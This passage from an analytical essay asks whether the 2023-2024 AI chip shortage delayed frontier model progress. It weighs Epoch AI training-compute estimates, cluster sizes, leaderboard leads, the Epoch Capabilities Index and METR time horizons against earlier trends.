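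Even with the list settled, four intervals are far too few to detect a three-month delay. They average 19 months, with a standard deviation of about 12. As a rough rule, an effect must be at least two standard errors to be distinguished from chance. For a three-month delay, the standard error, 12/√*n* for *n* affected intervals, could therefore be no more than 1.5 months. That would require 64 affected intervals, which would take about a century at OpenAI's average pace.

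### GPT-4's year in the lead

Epoch AI tracked which model, from any developer, had the highest score on its index at each point after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

The shortage came too late to explain much of GPT-4's lead, which lasted nearly all of 2023, even though the top spot began to change hands just as waits for the H100 were shortening. TSMC's packaging orders first exceeded its capacity around June 2023. There is a lag between packaging a chip and finishing a model, so the first models affected would have been due in early 2024 or later. Developers trying to beat GPT-4 in 2023 had to rely mostly on chips they already owned or had ordered long before. They may have diverted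 some of those chips to serving customers, as Altman's stated preference suggests, and this diversion could have had an effect sooner.

Two other explanations are more likely, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* mentions both. One is that GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out. A model that arrives six months ahead of the trend adds six months to the wait for the next record, even if nobody slows down. The other is that few companies could compete at that level in 2023 and many more could later. A chip shortage could also keep competitors out, but this one had hardly had time to do so in the first half of 2023.

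Missing chips should have mattered most from 2024 onward, and models did hold the lead somewhat longer then. GPT-4 had the longest lead in Epoch AI's data. The next three longest were those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84 days), o1-mini (96) and o1 (98), which ran consecutively from June 2024 to late March 2025. With leads of median length, five or six models would have led in that time. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the shortage had a delayed effect.

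A long lead can also result from a big improvement, since rivals need longer to match it. Epoch AI scores o1 six points above o1-mini, about as much as models without reasoning training gain in a year. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error, and notes that several later leads would be longer under a stricter rule. The index doesn't cover models from before 2023, so GPT-4's year in the lead can't be compared with GPT-3's time there, though Epoch AI thinks a similarly long lead before then is unlikely.

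On August 11, 2023, Romero (2023) wrote in *The GPU Shortage Has Forced AI Companies to Take a Break* that AI progress was slowing and that the break could last until 2024. The timing closely matched the top of Epoch AI's index, where no model passed GPT-4 until two months into 2024. But companies kept releasing products and adding chips for training. OpenAI shipped most of its London list that November, and the startup Inflection expected to have 22,000 H100s running by December. A model due in late 2023 would also have trained mainly on chips from before the shortage, so the shortage probably wasn't the reason no model passed GPT-4 that year.

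### Why GPT-4.5 took two years

GPT-4.5, known inside OpenAI as Orion, is the best-documented case of a large training run that overlapped with the shortage. At least three things could have made it late: OpenAI started late or was busy with something else, or the model turned out worse than expected.

The late start is well supported. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Members of the GPT-4.5 team said in 2025 that they had started the project about two years earlier, knowing that "a big new cluster" was on its way (extracts in Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*). Planning therefore began around spring 2023. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, the model's knowledge ends in October 2023, so the main run probably did not begin before that fall, at least half a year after GPT-4's release.

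Part of this gap can't be due to the shortage, because a run that started in spring 2023 would have needed chips ordered in 2022, before ChatGPT set off the boom. The shortage could explain the rest if the team planned its schedule around a new cluster, since late deliveries would have delayed the start of training. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, also said that the run needed more computing power than any one cluster could offer, so the team had to spread it over several, which it had not needed to do for GPT-4 (quoted by Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*). This is the closest thing to direct evidence that limited hardware complicated a frontier training run. But Tootoonchian did not say why no single cluster was big enough. The reason could have been too few chips, too little power at one site, or simply the ambition to train something larger than any existing building could hold.

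OpenAI gave a different explanation for the long gap. Mark Chen, its head of research, told Big Technology that the company had been largely focused on developing reasoning models. OpenAI did release such models during the gap, starting in September 2024, which supports his explanation. That doesn't entirely rule out a role for chips, since a company with more of them might have pursued both lines of work at full speed. Altman said in October 2024 that OpenAI could not ship as many things in parallel as it wanted, but the reason he gave was that the models had become complex (NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*).

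*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* cites anonymous employees who said that Orion already performed about as well as GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. By the end, its improvement over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's had been over GPT-3. The employees said that training on AI-generated text had made Orion too much like earlier models. OpenAI had finished training Orion by November 2024 but did not release it until late February, so at least three months of the wait came after training ended.

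Google and Anthropic had trouble similar to OpenAI's at the same time. Google employees said the next version of Gemini had disappointing results, and Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus slipped because the model was not good enough for its size and cost. The three companies got their chips in different ways, and Google trains on its own TPUs, so late H100s are unlikely to have caused the same problem at all three. A shortage of fresh, high-quality training data, which insiders also blamed, would have affected them all. These accounts come from unnamed employees, and the people who argued about them publicly had their own interests at stake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, needed investors to believe that larger models would keep improving. Ilya Sutskever, who thought the gains had leveled off, was running a new company with fewer chips than its rivals.

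Release dates can rule out a cause that came too late, as they do for most of GPT-4's year in the lead, and they can set an upper limit on a delay, as they do for the features on the London list. They cannot show how much of the 23 months before GPT-4.5 was due to waiting for a cluster, working on reasoning or repairing a weak model, because a developer can be doing all three at once. The training run's start date and chip count would help, but OpenAI has published neither.

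How much a late start mattered also depends on what the run produced. If late chip deliveries held Orion up by three months, OpenAI could otherwise have released GPT-4.5 in November 2024 instead of February 2025. By November, o1-preview had been out for two months, so an earlier GPT-4.5 might have changed the order of releases more than the abilities of the best model. The delay may have mattered more because it kept OpenAI from learning three months sooner that a bigger model trained in the usual way gave disappointing returns. OpenAI could then have moved people and chips to reasoning models earlier.

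## The size of training runs compared with the trend

OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, but outside researchers have estimated both, along with most other large training runs. Their estimates help show whether developers kept scaling up as fast during the shortage as before it. By mid-2024, the largest known run was about a quarter of the size expected from a trend of fivefold annual growth. The largest run was back on trend by February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. Late chip deliveries probably explain only part of the shortfall.

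### Estimating unpublished training runs

Epoch AI keeps a table of models that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter, or number stored in the model, so the total can be estimated if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8e25 FLOP.

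When only the hardware is known, researchers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. According to a SemiAnalysis report that Epoch AI quotes in its records of large clusters, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at 32–36% of peak. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the midpoints of those ranges give 2.2e25 FLOP, close to the 2.1e25 in the table. The inputs are less certain than this match suggests. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), also from SemiAnalysis, gives nearly the same total but puts the number of chips at about 20,000.

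For many models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developers have published too little for either calculation, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known figure for one model at a time and estimating it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

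Newer models tend to score higher for the same training compute because methods improve, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used to train newer ones. For this reason, Epoch AI gives no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also gives none for o1 and other reasoning models, because they use extra computation when answering as well. The "largest known run" is therefore the largest among models whose training compute outsiders can estimate.

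### How fast training runs were growing

In May 2024, Epoch AI put the growth in training compute at 4–5 times a year. The rate depends on which models and years the researchers include. The ranges below are 90% confidence intervals.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
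| Ten largest so far, at each release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest so far, at each release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models so far | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The 4.2× figure leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and used far more computation than other systems of its time. Including them lowers the growth rate since 2018 to 3.3× a year. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, with an interval of 4–6×.

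A trend that includes data from 2024 or later is not ideal for measuring the shortage's effect, because any slowdown would already have lowered it. Growth between two record-size training runs from before the shortage avoids this problem. Training compute rose seventyfold in the 33 months from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP) to GPT-4, or about 4.6× a year, so 4× and 5× are reasonable lower and upper estimates of the earlier trend.

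### How far behind the record fell

The projected size of a training run is the size of the starting run multiplied by *g*^*t*, where *g* is the annual growth factor and *t* is the number of years since the starting model's release. The table starts from GPT-4 and uses *g* = 5.

| Date | Largest known run | FLOP | Trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 2.1e25 | |
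| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 6.8e25 | 1.4-fold |
| July 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 1.9e26 | 3.8-fold |
| February 2025, just before Grok-3 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | 4.7e26 | 9-fold |
| February 2025, with Grok-3 | Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | 4.7e26 | None |

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record for training compute for over 14 months. The trend had passed its 5.0e25 FLOP in late September 2023, so the record was about ten months behind the trend by July 2024 and nearly 17 months behind just before Grok-3's release. Some of this lag is inevitable because the trend rises every day while the record moves in jumps, so the gap is always widest just before a new record.

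Changing the starting model or the growth rate changes the size of the gap considerably.

| Starting model | Growth per year | Trend, July 2024 | Shortfall, July 2024 | Trend, February 2025 | Grok-3 compared with trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5× | 1.9e26 | 3.8-fold | 4.7e26 | About equal |
| GPT-4 | 4× | 1.4e26 | 2.8-fold | 3.1e26 | 1.5 times as large |
| GPT-3 | 5× | 2.4e26 | 4.8-fold | 6.0e26 | About a quarter smaller |
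| GPT-3 | 4× | 9.5e25 | 1.9-fold | 2.1e26 | 2.2 times as large |

All four versions show a dip in mid-2024, but the estimates are too rough to show how deep it was. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute partly from benchmark scores and labels the figure low-precision. If Google used 1.1e26 FLOP, 2.2 times the estimate, the shortfall drops to 1.7-fold in the top row and disappears in the bottom row.

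Using release dates also makes the recovery look stronger than it was. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. xAI could not have waited nearly as long with Grok-3, because the cluster it used had been running for less than six months. If xAI finished training a month before release, a 5× trend based on training end dates would predict about 1e27 FLOP for Grok-3, more than twice what it actually used. By that measure, the largest training run was still about six months behind the trend in early 2025.

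The shortage's delivery delays were too short to explain most of the gap between the largest training run and the trend. The average buyer got chips about one and a half to three months late. If training compute grows 5× a year, a delay of that length makes the largest run 1.2 to 1.5 times smaller than it would have been. In July 2024, the largest run was 3.8 times smaller than the trend predicted. A developer that got its chips six months late would have been 2.2 times behind.

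If chips had been plentiful, developers might have exceeded the earlier trend, and the loss would be larger than the table shows. But late deliveries would have to account for that extra loss too, and a delay of a few months can explain only as much as before.

### Two opposite readings of the same models

In June 2024 Patel and Nishball agreed with people who thought AI had stagnated since GPT-4. They argued that models were all at about GPT-4's level because "no one has been able to massively increase the amount of compute" in a single model. A few weeks earlier, Epoch AI had concluded that growth in training compute "has not slowed down in recent years".

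Patel and Nishball hardly differ from Epoch AI on the facts. They put GPT-4 at 2.15e25 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure, and acknowledge that Gemini Ultra and Llama 3 405B used as much compute or more. But they treat Gemini Ultra as roughly the same size as GPT-4, while Epoch AI treats it as evidence that the trend was continuing, because its estimate of 5e25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra falls within the range the trend predicted. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× per year predicted 4e25 FLOP for December 2023, and growth of 5× per year predicted 8e25.

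The two analyses also cover slightly different periods. Epoch AI's data run to May 2024, but the last record-setting training run in them, Gemini Ultra, dates from December 2023, when the shortfall was still small. By mid-June 2024, a trend of 5× per year from GPT-4 had reached 1.6e26 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train Gemini Ultra.

The definition of growth matters more. Patel and Nishball were looking for a single model much larger than GPT-4, while Epoch AI fitted a line through many models over many years. Such a line can keep rising even when no new model exceeds the largest one so far. Between late 2023 and mid-2024, Anthropic, Mistral, Nvidia and several other developers released their first models above 1e25 FLOP. Each time one of these models replaced a smaller one in the top ten, the average size of the group rose.

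Epoch AI's data cannot rule out a recent slowdown. Its estimate of growth since February 2022 has an interval of 1.5–11.8× a year, so growth could have slowed or accelerated sharply. The claim that growth "has not slowed" is better read as "shows no clear sign of having slowed". Patel and Nishball were right, however, that growth in the size of the largest single training run had slowed since GPT-4.

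### Were developers unable to train larger models?

Patel and Nishball's explanation, that nobody was able to increase the compute in one model very much, is weaker than their description, because they also say that OpenAI had obtained more compute since GPT-4 and put most of it into smaller models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They call these models "overtrained", meaning that OpenAI used more training data than would give the best model for the same training budget. Training a smaller model this way takes more computation to reach a given level of ability, but the model then needs less computation for each answer. For a company with many millions of users, the savings can be much larger than the extra computation used in training.

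The shortage may have encouraged this, since OpenAI was short of chips to serve customers. But a company with plenty of chips would want lower running costs too, and OpenAI kept to this approach after H100s became easy to get. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining (the main training phase, in which a model learns from a mass of text). Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Reasoning training offered similar gains at much lower cost, so OpenAI had a reason to put off a bigger run.

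That article does give chips a role in 2025. It estimates that a run of 1e27 FLOP, which would have continued OpenAI's pattern of hundredfold jumps, needed at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. In practice, the run would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The article calls that "pretty irresponsible", since the company also needed chips for customers and experiments. Chips were short relative to very steep ambitions, because a hundredfold jump every two years requires, according to the article, ten times as much capacity every year.

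Meta's case also suggests that chip supply was not the only limit on the size of training runs. Meta was one of Nvidia's largest customers, and according to Epoch AI, it had two clusters of 24,576 H100s each by March 2024. Together, at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, they could have done about 1.7e26 operations, almost enough to match the trend for July 2024. Meta chose to train Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of these chips, a third of the total, using 3.8e25 operations. The larger run would have required Meta to make the two clusters work as one and set aside most other research, which a company might reasonably refuse to do.

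Developers can also make up for missing chips by training for longer. According to Epoch AI, the duration of frontier language model runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months. Meta trained for 72 days on 16,384 chips. Using the same chips for nine months would have given about 1.5e26 FLOP but delayed the model's release by more than half a year.

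More compute would not have guaranteed a better model. Patel and Nishball themselves say that Gemini Ultra, Llama 3 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron 340B failed to move beyond GPT-4 because of inferior design, even though their developers used similar or larger amounts of compute.

### Chips first, then buildings

Patel and Nishball also identify data center capacity as an obstacle, separate from packaging. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts of power, and in June 2024 no single data center building had room for a new installation of that size. If buildings were the limit, a full supply of H100s would not have led to larger runs any sooner.

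The dates when large clusters started running help separate the two causes. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the computing performance of the leading company-owned clusters grew 2.7× a year between 2019 and March 2025. The table compares the record holders in Epoch AI's data with that rate, starting from the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It leaves out two clusters that held the record for a week or less.

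| First running | Cluster | Chips | H100-equivalents | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Microsoft, for GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| August 2023 | Tesla | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| November 2023 | Microsoft Azure Eagle | 14,400 H100s | 14,400 | 37,000 |
| March 2024 | Meta | 24,576 H100s | 24,600 | 50,000 |
| September 2024 | xAI Colossus | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 81,000 |
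| February 2025 | xAI Colossus, enlarged | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 200,000 | 130,000 |

Clusters fell behind the trend before training runs did, because a developer needs a cluster before it can start a run. The largest cluster shortfall, about threefold, came in August 2023. The record cluster size then moved back toward the trend throughout the worst of the shortage and overtook it in September 2024.

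This timing is evidence against the packaging shortage as the main cause. Orders for packaging first exceeded TSMC's capacity around June 2023, and by August the record for training run size had already hardly grown for 16 months. The change from one chip generation to the next explains that pause better. Nvidia sold only about 60,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023 and 150,000 in the second, so a cluster of 30,000, the size needed to keep up with the trend, would have taken a fifth of the second quarter's output. The packaging shortage probably slowed the recovery.

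Chips seem to have been a tighter limit than data center capacity in 2023. A cluster of 30,000 H100s needs about 45 megawatts and would have fit in one large building. SemiAnalysis estimated that each building at a Microsoft site in Arizona could hold 32,000 H100s. Inflection's 22,000-chip cluster would have been the largest in the world, but Epoch AI still lists it as planned and says it is unclear whether it was finished.

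By mid-2024, buildings and power mattered more than chip supply. The 100,000 H100s in Colossus were about 15% of the number Nvidia sold in the second quarter of that year. Finding somewhere to run them was harder, and xAI converted an old factory in Memphis. xAI's *Our gigafactory* says that others told the company to expect a build time of 24 months, but that it finished in four and then doubled the cluster in 92 days. A developer that started a 24-month project in early 2023, when the boom began, would have opened its site in early 2025 however quickly Nvidia delivered. xAI showed that a site could be ready sooner, but other developers may not all have been able to find a suitable building.

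Two of the biggest training runs of this period left much less spare cluster capacity than Pilz and colleagues' general finding suggests. They report that the largest company-owned clusters consistently had ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. If chips reach 40% of peak speed, as Pilz and colleagues assume, the GPT-4 cluster had about 2.5 times the performance OpenAI needed, and Meta's had about three times what Llama 3.1 405B needed. These ratios use the chips' 8-bit speed. At 16-bit precision, which both runs used, they fall to about 1.2 and 1.6. OpenAI therefore had little room to train a much bigger model than GPT-4 on the same cluster in the same time.

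All the cluster figures are incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Google's chips are especially hard to track. Newer records from Epoch AI include a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, that had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, three weeks before xAI switched on Colossus. If other large sites are missing from the data, the shortfall in the second half of 2023 could be smaller than it looks.

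### One model closed the gap

Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 1e26 FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* had listed none in October 2024. xAI needed 100,000 H100s for about four and a half months to do 4.6e26 operations at 40% of peak speed, and it released the model five and a half months after switching on its Colossus cluster. The date of the first model above 1e26 FLOP therefore depended largely on when the cluster opened.

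Without xAI, the dip would have lasted longer. The largest model from any other developer in Epoch AI's table at the end of February 2025 is GPT-4.5, at 6.4e25 FLOP, just over an eighth of the trend value. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o rank below Gemini Ultra, at 3.8e25 each, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6e25. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, at 1.5e26 but labels that figure speculative. Even if the figure is correct, it was just over a fifth of the trend value for that month.

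A lone leader is fairly normal, however. In its 2025 study of compute thresholds, Epoch AI found that a median of three models a year since 2010 had used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The first half of 2025 fits this pattern, since GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all exceeded a tenth of Grok-3's figure. Still, the recovery was not industry-wide. In early 2025 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had far more chips than in 2023, yet none of them had released a model known to have used even a third of Grok-3's training compute.

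GPT-4.5 may be an exception, because the estimate of 6.4e25 operations is probably too low. At 40% of peak speed, 18,500 H100s, fewer than Meta had in one of its clusters, could have done that much work in 100 days. But OpenAI's chief system architect said the run was too big for any single cluster. In its notes, Epoch AI names Microsoft's Arizona site as a likely place for the training and suggests it had about 75,000 H100s by mid-2024, though it describes the evidence as mostly inference and rumor. Newer records in Epoch AI's data center list give a lower figure, the equivalent of 58,000 H100s in January 2025. Even that many chips could have done 2e26 operations in 100 days.

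The error may come from how Epoch AI estimated the GPT-4.5 figure, which it labels low-precision and seems to have inferred from benchmark scores. That method underestimates the size of a model that scores worse than its size would suggest, as GPT-4.5 reportedly did. The entry for Claude Opus 4 in the same table also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model, which makes little sense if GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4e25 FLOP. If the true figure was 2e26, OpenAI was only about a factor of 2.5 below the trend in February 2025, and most of the apparent gap between xAI and its nearest rival disappears.

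### The largest runs in late 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Growth of 5× per year from GPT-4 would have reached 5.9e27 FLOP by then, about twelve times as much, and growth of 4× per year would have reached 2.7e27. The apparent shortfall is much larger than in July 2024.

A lack of physical capacity at a single site can't explain the shortfall from the trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) put the largest data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, enough to do about 5e27 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Developers may have trained larger models without revealing enough for outsiders to estimate their size. They may also have preferred to use chips for reasoning training, experiments and serving customers. You told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a pretraining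 run of 1e27 operations until 2027.

The pause has barely changed the published growth rate. Epoch AI still reports growth of 5× a year since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about 5×, adding only that the largest runs have probably passed 1e26. A rate fitted over six years changes little when one year brings no new known record, as was also the case in 2024. The 2026 gap also makes the earlier gap weaker evidence of a chip shortage, since the known record can fall far behind the trend even when a developer could fit a much larger run into one data center.

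## Benchmark scores compared with trends and earlier forecasts

Test scores measure how good the best model was at each date more directly than the size of training runs does, because better methods can make up for smaller runs. The scores hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4, then began to climb quickly in early 2024. Reasoning models explain most of that acceleration better than the late arrival of chips would. The scores are also too imprecise to reveal a delay of a few months.

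### How the index combines different tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored as a percentage. No single benchmark covers the whole period, because models may fail almost every question one year and newer models may get nearly all of them right two years later. The ECI links many benchmarks so that models tested on different ones can be compared.

Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

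score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. For example, if two benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, a model with a capability of 140 would score 39% on the first and 25% on the second. A model at 150 would score 59% and 72%.

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a single scale. If one model has scores on an old test and a newer one, and another has scores on the newer test and a very hard one, the formula can compare all three tests and both models. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once from the scores alone, without release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume a steady trend.

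The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores have meaning. A single score also doesn't show how a model's skills differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that some Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that uses images.

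### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a date when progress sped up. They fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of record-setting models and found the meeting point that best fit the data. That point was April 2024, and the second line was 1.95 times as steep as the first. When they tested the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

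Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with more data. Its standard index leaves out models from before 2023, but Epoch AI relaxed its rules here to include models from as early as December 2021. Of 149 models, 17 set a record. The best-fitting break in the trend was April 8, 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Epoch AI then resampled the data and refitted the lines many times, which gave 90% ranges of 6–11 points a year for the earlier rate, 13–18 for the later one, and March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024 for the break. The acceleration is therefore fairly secure, but its date could be off by many months. The two analyses share much of their data, so their agreement on April is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

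One point in the fit, a score of 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, seems to be wrong. Epoch AI's newer data list two versions of that model, at 127.2 in May and 132.7 in September, so the May point probably uses the September version's score. Replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would then have been the next record holder, moves the best break only to early May.

A bigger problem for studying the shortage is that the "before" line, which runs from December 2021 to April 2024, averages the period before the shortage with most of the shortage itself. Splitting the same data into shorter intervals gives different results.

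| From | To | Gain (points) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 21.8 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 7.2 | 7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 3.4 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.4 | 28 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 17.6 | 15 |

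The rate before the shortage was either 7 or 17 points a year, depending on whether the calculation starts with Gopher, an early DeepMind model, or with GPT-3.5 three months later. Progress after 2024 only returned to its old pace if that rate was 17, but became faster if it was 7. The scores are too uncertain to show which rate is right, because Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110 and GPT-3.5's from 104 to 122.

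The flat stretch is clear in either case, but it came too early for the shortage to have caused it. It coincides with the year GPT-4 led, when rivals were still training mostly on chips they had ordered before the boom.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Because task length is measured in human time, a model with a 20-minute horizon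 may finish 20-minute tasks much faster.

When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The table gives METR's original estimates and confidence intervals, as compiled by Epoch AI. The last column comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks but re-measured only some of the models.

| Model | Released | Original estimate (minutes) | Interval | Revised estimate |
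|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 2.5–9.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.6 | 4.2–16 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 6.4 | 2.9–13 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo, updated | April 2024 | 6.6 | 3.2–12 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 | 9.5–34 | |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 | 12–41 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 30 | 14–59 | |
| GPT-4o, updated | November 2024 | 9.2 | 4.2–18 | 5–6 |
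| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 18–84 | |

Horizons followed a pattern similar to the index's, barely changing from GPT-4 to the spring of 2024 and then rising quickly. The revision almost eliminates GPT-4 Turbo's apparent gain in November 2023, which makes the flat period even flatter. The first large jump came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

METR's long-run growth estimates vary with the tasks and dates chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original 2025 paper, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of that rate. On the revised tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR also corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for earlier ones,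 according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

Unlike the standard index, METR's original series includes models from well before the shortage, so it allows a rough projection. The horizon rose from about 0.15 minutes for GPT-3 in May 2020 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling every six and a half months. The table extends that rate forward from GPT-4.

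| Date | Projected horizon (minutes) | Longest measured horizon (minutes) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 27 | 19 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3.5 months behind |
| December 2024 | 51 | 39 (o1) | 2.5 months behind |
| April 2025 | 78 | 91 (o3) | 1.5 months ahead |

A lag of about three months in the second half of 2024 is close in size and timing to what late chip deliveries might have caused. But the result is based on two models, and GPT-4's interval alone spans a factor of four, or two doublings, which is 13 months of progress at this rate. The lag also depends on using the older set of tasks. With GPT-4's revised horizon of 3.5 minutes, the projection for April 2025 drops to 37 minutes, and METR's revised figure for o3 is 121 minutes, well above that projection. This comparison is also imperfect, because METR did not re-measure GPT-3.

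### Did chips or reasoning models change the trend?

Waits for the H100 fell sharply in early 2024, but too late to explain why the index turned upward in April. A developer that ordered chips in February 2024 would still have needed to receive and install them, then train and test a model, so it would have released that model near the end of the year.

In a better version of this argument, the break came from a new generation of chips, the H100s, which developers received during the shortage. H100 shipments grew quickly through 2023, so developers could have begun training on them that fall and released the results the following spring. If so, the shortage only delayed the break. A delay of one and a half to three months would have moved it from January or February to April. The 90% range for the break's date is 17 months wide, which is too wide to confirm or rule out such a shift.

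The models that set records that spring also didn't use much more training compute than GPT-4. Most estimates of their compute can't be used to show this, because Epoch AI derived them from benchmark scores. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, Epoch AI estimated about 2.7e25 FLOP from Dario Amodei's statement that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Another Epoch AI estimate is 3.6e25 FLOP. Both are less than twice GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP, yet METR measured a time horizon more than three times as long as GPT-4's. A much bigger training run doesn't explain that gain, so Anthropic must have improved its data or methods. Extra chips may have helped it do so by allowing more experiments.

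OpenAI released the first reasoning models on September 12, 2024, five months after the fitted break and more than three weeks after the end of its 90% range. This timing also seems to weaken the case for reasoning models, but the fit itself can produce the mismatch because it forces the two lines to meet.

Epoch AI's newer analysis allows for a sudden jump. Using data from September 2026, it fits one line to record-setting models without reasoning training and another to record-setting reasoning models. The first line rises about 6 points a year and the second about 14. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the second line was already 4.7 points above the first. Since the second line rises 7.8 points a year faster, extending it backward makes it cross the first about 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A method that can't represent a sudden jump will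 tend to put the break near that crossing, even if nothing changed then, so a jump in September can look like a change in slope in the spring.

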